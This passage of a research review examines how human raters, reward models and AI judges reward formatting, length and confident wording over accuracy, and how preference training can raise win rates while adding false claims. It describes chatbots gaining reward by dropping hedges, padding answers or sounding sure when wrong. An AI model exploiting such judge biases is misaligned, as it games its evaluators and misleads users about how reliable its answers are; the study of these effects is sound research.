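Longer explanations did not help people spot errors. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, and the analysis moderately supported there being no real difference. Longer explanations therefore raised people's trust without helping them judge the answer, and the theory that length wins votes independently of the facts depends on this result.

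The effect of expressed doubt is harder to call a bias, because it makes sense to trust a speaker less when they admit to being unsure. Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if the wording were honest by keeping only the ratings in which it matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more often. This suggests that people respond sensibly to stated confidence but are misled when it doesn't reflect the model's internal confidence. A model that learns to sound sure regardless would remove a cue that people can use.

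### Choosing between two answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5. They checked 517 ChatGPT answers themselves and found incorrect information in 52%. They then gave twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to the same question, with identical fonts and code formatting. The programmers rated both answers, said which they preferred and guessed which one a machine had written.

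Twelve participants preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's in 65% of 56 comparisons. They rated the human answers as more correct, concise and useful, and about equally comprehensive. Ten participants named correctness as a main reason for their choices. This suggests that comparisons don't always reward polish over substance.

The twelve participants still failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers, and seven of them blamed ChatGPT's logical, readable and comprehensive explanations. Under the simplified rule in the previous section, a judge who catches 61% of errors still prefers a guess to an admission of ignorance if the guess has more than about an 18% chance of being right.

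ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions (63%) incorrectly, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred were incorrect. If their comparisons were spread evenly over the questions, they chose ChatGPT about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 21% of the time when it was right. Careful checking should produce the opposite pattern. However, each programmer got through only about five questions, so the figures may depend on which questions they reached, and about 20 choices are too few to support a firm conclusion. The programmers also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so some may have chosen based on their opinion of ChatGPT.

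### Acting on wrong advice

Outside experiments, chatbot users rarely see two answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens when people receive a single answer that is wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these details wrong almost every time.

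In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without the model, and 6% and 3% with it. The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The fourth and fifth reminded people of the payments at every question, and the fifth also displayed the model's advice whether or not they asked for it.

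| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice attempted more questions and got fewer right. The third experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI advice and 75.9 with it.

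The payments are equivalent to the "net score" scheme from the previous section, so answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages from the fifth experiment, people who saw the advice lost about 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for those who didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline questions, but found no sign of this. In both groups, money raised the share of declined questions modestly or not at all.

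These experiments compare having an answer with not having one. None varied how confident the advice sounded, so they don't isolate the effect of style. They also don't show that people were foolish to follow the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because the model failed on them, and they note that more capable models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest. Someone who has learned that chatbots are usually right has some reason to trust one over a vague memory of a film. The experiments do show that a plausible wrong answer can leave people much surer of themselves, and a satisfied user who later rates that answer will probably rate it well.

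Manner does seem to matter when people take advice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that gave misinformation. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Here too, people judged one source rather than choosing between answers.

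### Whether people could have checked

A more charitable reading of these results is that people go by clarity because they can't verify every sentence, and clear, complete answers are usually better. On this reading, they misjudge answers because facts are hard to check, not because they have bad taste.

In Smith, Chilton and Bragg's *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled people compared two sets of notes on ableist language in short stories, one by GPT-4o and one compiled from other disabled people's notes. They agreed with both sets equally but preferred GPT-4o's, partly for its accessible style. The study didn't test factual accuracy, but this preference can be explained without assuming that readers made a mistake. It is reasonable to choose the more readable of two answers that seem equally sound, and doing so causes harm only when the answers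 aren't equally sound and the reader hasn't noticed.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also missed errors that they could have found without any outside source, which weakens the claim that people simply can't check. Experts found that 19.3% of the assertive answers misrepresented the prompt, for example with a detail in a summary that didn't match the article, while crowdworkers marked 2.6%. The gap was much smaller for cautious answers, at 14.6% against 8.5%. Crowdworkers also overlooked repetition, which they could have noticed just by reading the answer. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the experts marked it in 10.5%. Ignorance of the subject can't explain why someone misses a repeated point, though the expert counts are small here too.

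The film questions give a second reason for doubt. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. They were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount. This means that for roughly 18 questions in every 100, someone who would have been right alone ended up wrong. These people knew enough to reject the AI's advice, or could at least have guessed well, but they didn't do so.

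People may miss errors they are able to check because checking takes more effort than the task seems to deserve. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers earned 60 pence for marking errors in two answers and 30 pence for scoring two answers overall, and the median rate came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent under three minutes marking errors in a pair and under a minute and a half when they only scored quality. The instructions told error-markers to use Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to read what they found.

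The twelve programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study had about four minutes per pair, could search the web (though not Stack Overflow), and could run the code. All of them tested at least part of an answer. They recognized 61% of the incorrect answers, whereas the crowd counted 21% as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the experts did. Time and tools probably explain some of that difference. But code is also easier to test than a claim in a product description, and neither study gave some people more time than others, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference time and tools explain.

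The effect of expertise is even harder to assess. Six of the programmers blamed a lack of it for the errors they missed, but a statistical test found no significant link between knowing a topic and overlooking errors in it. With twelve people, the test could have detected only a large effect. In Steyvers and colleagues' exam questions, where few participants had specialist knowledge, people accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. This suggests that a judge who knows too little about the subject can't catch errors merely by being sceptical. The experts in the assertiveness study were researchers who checked carefully, not subject specialists, so their higher counts reflect effort more than knowledge.

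Money at stake has a modest effect. In the film experiments, it raised correct answers among people with AI advice by 5 to 7 percentage points, partly because they asked for the advice less often. In the fourth experiment, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Even so, people with AI advice and money at stake got far fewer answers right than people who never saw the advice. The incentive was only ten cents, and a larger one might do more.

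Liao and Sundar found that verification options could restore some scepticism toward a chatty but unreliable chatbot. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on what appears to be the same experiment, only actually checking the facts protected participants from false health advice, and about half of the 477 participants did so.

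Changing the questions that judges answer may be the easiest remedy. Hosking and colleagues also had the annotators who marked errors give an overall score afterwards. Those scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of error types. Asking people to mark errors first makes the errors they find count for more in the overall score, but it doesn't help them find errors that they would need a source to detect.

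## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Training usually reinforces answers based on scores from a reward model or an AI judge, rather than having a person judge every answer. The biases of that model or judge can therefore matter more than those of the people whose choices it learned from. It is also easier to test than people are, because researchers can give it many versions of the same answer and compare the scores.

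Some tests change an answer's style but not its facts, to measure how much style alone raises the score. Others insert an error while keeping the style fixed, which measures how much the error lowers the score. Having the reward model or judge compare a stylish wrong answer with a plain correct one then shows which effect is larger.

When answers are equally correct, reward models and AI judges usually give higher scores to those with bold text and lists, and they nearly always score a claim higher without a hedge than with one. Longer answers used to score higher too, but newer models differ, and some penalize length.

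When a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature, it usually changes others too. To account for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature under study, such as jargon, and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both texts had been rewritten by a model.

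Most of these tests count how often the styled version scores higher, not by how much. If a reward model adds 0.1 points to any answer with a list, the list wins every time against an otherwise identical answer. But in a Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to people choosing the list only 52% of the time. A win rate near 100% shows a bias is consistent, but the bias could still be small. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, while PPO responds to the size of the gaps.

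### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had seven chatbots answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each feature they studied, they took answers that contained it and removed it, which gave them 200 pairs of answers with and without the feature. The table shows how often six of their seven judges and reward models chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. An unbiased judge would choose it about 50% of the time.

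| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |

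Only the preference for bold text was nearly universal. Emojis and an affirmative tone helped with some reward models and hurt with others. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

More recent judges still favour formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and allowed ties. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no bias and 1 means markdown always won. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10. The order of the two answers, which used to sway AI judges a lot, had little effect (0.04 at most).

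It's less clear whether people share this preference. Two human annotators chose markdown in 57% of 30 of Soumik's pairs on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to rule out that people prefer markdown 70% of the time. But Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 short questions, and people chose the version with a list about as often as the reward models did. Models chose it 89.5% of the time. The results may differ because of the questions, since a list suits "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" better than it suits an explanation or an argument.

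### Length and length-controlled win rates

Soumik also had the judges compare answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. On the same scale, where positive numbers now mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer had been truncated and was missing content, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to distinguish useful length from padding, at least in clear cases. These results come from 50 expanded and 25 truncated pairs.

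Some newer reward models are biased against long answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older model scored the correct solution above the wrong one more often when the correct solution was wordy. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

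Length-controlled win rates correct for length after the judging is over. Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts in AlpacaEval. In simplified form, it is

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(a_m + k_m\,h(\ell_m - \ell_b) + d_m(x)\big)$$

where $a_m$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the fixed opponent $b$, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, $h$ squeezes the difference in length into the range from −1 to 1, and $d_m(x)$ allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. For GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%.

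The correction leaves other style features alone. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one writes longer ones with more bold text and lists. If the judge adds 0.6 points for the length and 0.8 for the formatting, that model's raw win rate is 80%. Length control lowers it to 69%, although a fair result would be 50%. (Chatbot Arena's style control extends the same idea to markdown formatting in human votes.)

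The length adjustment doesn't correct for factual errors either. If the two answers about the goalkeeper were equally long and one included the invented cup final, the length term would be zero and that answer would keep any credit the judge gave it for the invention. The adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for including more correct information. It changes only the ranking, so if developers use the same verdicts as training data, the model still learns from the unadjusted verdicts.

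### Hedging and stated confidence

A good judge should rank a correct answer above the same answer with a hedge, since the hedge is unnecessary. But it should rank a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one, because the hedge warns the reader. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to general knowledge and reasoning questions. All five reward models scored the unhedged wrong answer significantly higher than the hedged one. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often scored unhedged wrong answers higher.

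Reward models also favour answers that state high numerical confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When the same answer was shown once with a score of 7 or more and once with a score of 3 or less, the reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, even for rejected answers. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer had the low one, the models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without scores.

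If a hedge always lowers the score, a chatbot can raise its reward by dropping hedges from every answer, including answers it is likely to get wrong.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added either hedges or expressions of certainty to the worse of two answers. Both made AI judges reject that answer more often, but hedges had the larger effect, up to 17.1 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. The judges favoured neutral statements, so a chatbot would gain by leaving out "I think" but not by adding "I am certain". Larger and more capable judges were less sensitive to both.

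### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both the correctness and the style of answers. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted factual errors in response to a jailbreak prompt. Human annotators checked both versions. GPT-4o also produced each version in three styles: detailed with markdown, detailed in plain text, and a summary of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The benchmark has similar sets for mathematics, code and safety.

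Every correct version is paired with every wrong version, for nine comparisons per prompt. In the "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in the "normal" ones both answers have the same style, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer has the richer style.

We can estimate how much style counts from the scores. Suppose being correct adds $c$ points and having the richer style adds $s$. Easy accuracy is then $\sigma(c+s)$ and hard accuracy is $\sigma(c-s)$, so we can solve for $c$ and $s$. As a check, $\sigma(c)$ is within four percentage points of the normal accuracy for each of these models.

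| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $c$ | Richer style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |

The Skywork model had the best overall score of the nearly 40 models tested, yet a richer style raised its ratings slightly more than correctness did. Among the top 20, SOLAR scored highest on the hard comparisons and lowest on the easy ones, in both cases because it mildly favored plainer answers. A high score on the hard comparisons therefore doesn't prove that a model is good at finding errors.

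In one example from the benchmark, a reward model barely penalized an error. It gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, which is 0.18 above the correct answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, that difference makes the ideal RLHF solution multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer relative to the correct one by about 6.

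The overall figures also include safety prompts, where reward models do well because a harmful reply is easy to tell from a refusal. Skywork's hard accuracy was 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, both far below chance.

Hard scores are still near 50% in a newer test. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which scored between 44.6% and 60.0%, with an average of 52.5%. Four of the five date from 2024 and none has more than 8 billion parameters, so larger current models may do better. These scores also aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because RM-Mistral-7B scored 44.6% here but 34.9% in 2024. *BiasReducer* probably averaged the results differently.

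The same five models did worse on a "style-conflict" test set that Liu, Miao and colleagues built from human votes in Chatbot Arena, agreeing with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time. However, the pairs in this set are exceptions by design, chosen because style and preference conflict, so a model that used style as a sensible clue to what people usually like would do badly on them.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) also found that factual errors had little effect on an AI judge's scores. The researchers altered one model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with GPT-4's. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers without removing any facts lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

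The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the error affected one claim while the sarcasm affected every sentence. GPT-4o-mini was also a weak judge, even in 2024. But the error was meant to be serious, such as saying that a condition never holds when it always does, and 13% is a small penalty for that.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and three other qualities, as well as overall preference. Across the models they tested, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), but the correctness rating also correlated strongly (0.88). Each judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised them all. The experiment with altered answers is better evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

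### When judges catch errors

Judges do much better when the wrong answer has no stylistic advantage. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 475 factuality prompts, mostly from real users. Each has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Some of the wrong answers contain natural errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes.

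| Reward model or AI judge | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

A model chooses correctly only when it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones, so an accuracy of 84.6% means it beats any one wrong answer about 85% to 95% of the time. That is well above the rate at which crowdworkers found errors, reported in the previous section. The newer Skywork model also scored almost 15 points higher than the 2024 version of the same size, which had topped RM-Bench.

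The test probably makes error detection look easier than it is. Malik and colleagues used two language models to label answers as accurate or inaccurate and kept only the answers on which both agreed. This filter removes many of the doubtful cases, and an answer would count as accurate if both models missed its error. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, so the scores may overstate how well a judge would do in training.

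A model can score well here and still be influenced by style. The newer Skywork model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, also preferred confidently worded wrong answers to hedged ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that this model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases.

AI judges can score higher when they reason before giving a final verdict. In *CAMEL* (2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that first names the better answer and can then reconsider. Writing a reflection before the final verdict raised its score on RM-Bench from 74.8% to 84.2%, averaged over the easy, normal and hard comparisons. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with clear right answers, reflection raised its score from 65.2% to 71.6%. Three older reward models in Wang, He and colleagues' *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026)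 scored 58% to 64% on JudgeBench, where chance is 50%.

The instructions given to a judge also matter. Zhu and colleagues told theirs to reject inaccurate answers before considering completeness, and to ignore length. Soumik asked judges to rate accuracy and four other criteria, reason step by step, and compare each pair of answers in both orders. These instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points, to 69.5%. But agreement with people is a weaker goal than accuracy, because people also miss errors.

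Reasoning can help a judge find a faulty calculation or a contradiction, but it can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know, such as whether an obscure goalkeeper played in a cup final. To check that, the judge needs a reference answer or a search like those that FActScore and VeriScore run, and even a search can lead it to reject true claims. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so on obscure subjects it relies on what it learned in training and on how the answer looks.

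### Where the biases come from

Some of the bias is already in the preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers were longer than losing ones by 20% in human votes from Chatbot Arena, by 36% in GPT-4's judgments for AlpacaEval, and by 13% in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly. In a sample of the data behind several Skywork reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time.

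A very small amount of biased data is enough to change a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding roughly 100 pairs in which a list always won (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. When they removed all bold text from the data, the model still chose the version with bold text 57.5% of the time, so the preference data isn't the only source of bias. The underlying language model may be another.

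Reward models can also exaggerate preferences in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that learned only this preference would add 0.18 points for jargon. As the 0.1-point example showed, even a small bonus could make jargon win nearly every time when nothing else differs. Part of the apparent exaggeration therefore comes from counting each win equally, however small the margin.

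But counting can't explain why a reward model would favor features that people dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how well five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) predicted the choices of people and of a reward model on the same rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, indicating mild dislike, and +0.36 for the reward model. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. On lists they differed only about 15% of the time, so the preference for lists looks inherited from people rather than exaggerated.

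Reward models most likely favor jargon because style and quality are correlated in ordinary answers. People who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary, so answers with technical terms win slightly more often. People may have been rewarding the knowledge, but the reward model learned to reward the vocabulary as well. When a rewrite adds the vocabulary without the knowledge, the reward model still scores it higher, even though people no longer prefer it. Length works similarly, since complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones.

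Biases toward style are hard to remove without making answers worse in other ways. Style features carry some information about quality and are correlated with each other, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In one of their training runs, a penalty on length made a chatbot's answers shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate.

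## Training experiments that measured win rate and accuracy together

A judge's bias can make a chatbot less accurate only if training passes the bias on to the chatbot. The direct test is to train a model on preferences and compare it with the original model on how often its answers win and how many of its claims are true. Few researchers have measured both on the same model, and their results don't all agree.

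### More wins and more false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that is weak by current standards. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions, each paired with the best answer that volunteers had written. The fine-tuned model then answered about 20,000 other instructions several times each and graded its own answers. The researchers used these grades to form pairs of answers and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. No person chose between the answers, so this part of the experiment tests an AI judge's preferences rather than the public's.

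GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. An automatic version of FActScore checked the claims in biographies of 183 people, in answers to the 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for facts, and in answers to 141 prompts from the FAVA collection. In the table, "false" means false claims per answer, and every win rate is against the model trained with standard DPO.

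| Training | Win rate | Biographies: precision | Biographies: false | AlpacaEval facts: precision | AlpacaEval facts: false | FAVA: precision | FAVA: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 44.7% | 26.8 | 38.6% | 29.0 | 54.4% | 25.8 |
| SFT, then standard DPO | 50.0% | 42.3% | 35.0 | 41.6% | 34.6 | 52.9% | 26.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on facts only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 23.9 | 48.2% | 19.0 | 57.9% | 15.9 |
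| SFT, then DPO on both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 30.3 | 45.0% | 28.7 | 56.4% | 23.3 |
| Repaired SFT | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.5 | 41.4% | 27.7 | 54.2% | 22.4 |
| Repaired SFT, then DPO on both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 28.5 | 48.7% | 25.5 | 58.9% | 22.2 |

The model trained with standard DPO won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from. In biographies, its precision fell by 2.4 points and its false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per answer. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, its precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but its false claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. Someone who looked only at precision on those prompts would conclude that preference training had made the model more truthful.

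The difference comes from the claims the model added. The average biography gained 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so only about 30% of the net addition was true. On the AlpacaEval prompts, about 53% of the net addition was true, which was higher than the model's earlier average, so precision rose. On FAVA, 87% was true, yet precision fell slightly. This can happen because FActScore averages each answer's percentage, so a short answer counts as much as a long one, and a few short answers that got worse can outweigh many true claims in long ones.

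Length accounts for much of this. After standard DPO, biographies were 22% longer and contained 31% more false claims, while answers to the factual AlpacaEval prompts were 64% longer and contained 19% more false claims. False claims grew faster than the text only in the biographies. The extra length probably also accounts for part of the 72.9% win rate, because judges of GPT-4 Turbo's generation favoured long answers and these head-to-head win rates are not adjusted for length.

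Two biographies reported by Lin and colleagues also fit the prediction that accuracy losses are larger on obscure subjects. Every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. For Marianne McAndrew, an actress about whom the model probably knew little, the SFT model wrote a short biography, while the version trained with standard DPO wrote a detailed one with many errors. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with training that teaches the model to give a level of detail it can get right only for famous people.

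TruthfulQA scores showed none of this. On the multiple-choice version, the SFT model answered 30.8% of questions correctly, and the model trained with standard DPO answered 30.5% correctly. This is unsurprising because models don't write any text in that version, but a study that used only TruthfulQA would have reported no effect.

### What happened when facts counted

The "facts only" version used DPO on pairs chosen for factual precision alone. A separate reward model split each answer into claims, looked them up and calculated the share that were correct. The answer with the highest share became the preferred one in the pair, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. False claims fell on all three test sets, by about a third on the factual AlpacaEval prompts. The resulting model won 40.8% of its comparisons with the standard DPO model, while the SFT model won 27.1%. Training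 for accuracy alone therefore also raised the win rate, but by less than standard DPO did.

Combining the two kinds of pairs gave a model that matched standard DPO's win rate and made fewer false claims. Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT stage. They kept the human-written answers for instructions that don't call for facts. For factual instructions, they gave the original pretrained model five examples of the format and had it write the answers, so that SFT would reinforce only claims the model could already produce.

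The fully repaired model won 51.2% of comparisons with standard DPO, and its precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher. It was also more accurate on the other two sets. But compared with the SFT model it started from, it was less precise on biographies and made 28.5 false claims per biography, up from 19.5. It also made six more true claims per biography, so a reader who wants breadth might accept the trade. On the other two sets, it made more true claims than the SFT model without making more false ones. The repair therefore removed most of the damage on ordinary factual questions but only some of it on biographies.

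The fix worked less well when the reward model checked only the sentences that the chatbot had classified as factual. Precision in biographies dropped to 42.9%, and false claims rose to 36.8, slightly more than with standard DPO. Lin and colleagues think the classification was too inaccurate. They also found that adding the factuality score to the ordinary grade and forming pairs from the total worked about as well as using two separate sets of pairs.

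### Training on unfamiliar facts

Before the main experiment, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot on the smaller Llama 2 7B, with accuracy as the only goal. They had the pretrained model write training biographies of 500 people in two ways, from memory and with retrieved documents. Using the documents raised the biographies' precision from 39.1% to 55.4%.

| Llama 2 7B | Winning answers | Losing answers | Precision | True claims | False claims |
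|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | – | – | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with documents | – | – | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | From memory | – | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | With documents | – | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, most factual | From memory, least factual | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | With documents | From memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

SFT on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model, and DPO that favoured them over the model's own answers cut precision to 23.5%. The preferred answers in those pairs were more factual on average than the rejected ones, so judges who prefer falsehoods can't explain the drop. Wrong labels are therefore not the whole cause of fabrication after preference training.

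Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training on unfamiliar facts. Suppose a winning answer about a goalkeeper correctly names the cup final he played in, but the model has never encountered that fact. Training makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, and also to name a cup final when asked about other goalkeepers. If it has no information about them, the final it names may be wrong.

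The main experiment partly supports this explanation. After SFT on human-written answers, which may contain facts the model didn't know, the model made 26.8 false claims per biography. When its own answers replaced the human ones for factual instructions, false claims fell to 19.5, while true claims fell only slightly, from 21.1 to 19.9. Since the human answers also differed in style and length, unfamiliar facts may not account for the whole difference.

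Exposure to unfamiliar facts probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in precision in the pilot. SFT on the document-based answers exposed the model to the same facts, and lowered precision by only 2.2 points compared with SFT on answers from memory. Precision fell to 23.5% when DPO also lowered the probability of the model's own answers, including the true claims in them as well as the false ones.

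In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on texts about new subjects, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The winner in each pair was a reference answer, and the loser was the model's own reply to the same question. About two thirds of the losing replies agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in wording or length. Standard DPO penalized them anyway, and accuracy didn't improve.

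Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy reverses every pair in which the losing reply was right, so that those pairs favour the model's own wording. It also weights the reversed pairs so that their pull on style cancels that of the unreversed pairs. If two pairs in five have a factual error, the other three are reversed and each gets a weight of 2/3, because 2 × 1 = 3 × 2/3. Ideally, only the difference in facts remains. With this change, accuracy rose using the same reference answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't measure a win rate, but their result shows that a preference pair can do harm when both replies are correct.

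### When the preferred answer is the false one

Wrong labels can still matter, and Chaduvula and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate their effect. They took pairs from Skywork's preference data, a mixture of human and AI judgments, and had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or hallucinated. They added answers into which a language model had inserted two or three plausible errors. They then selected 45,000 pairs and used them to train seven chatbots of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already tuned to follow instructions.

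The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The last three columns are for the repair described below.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Flipping and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
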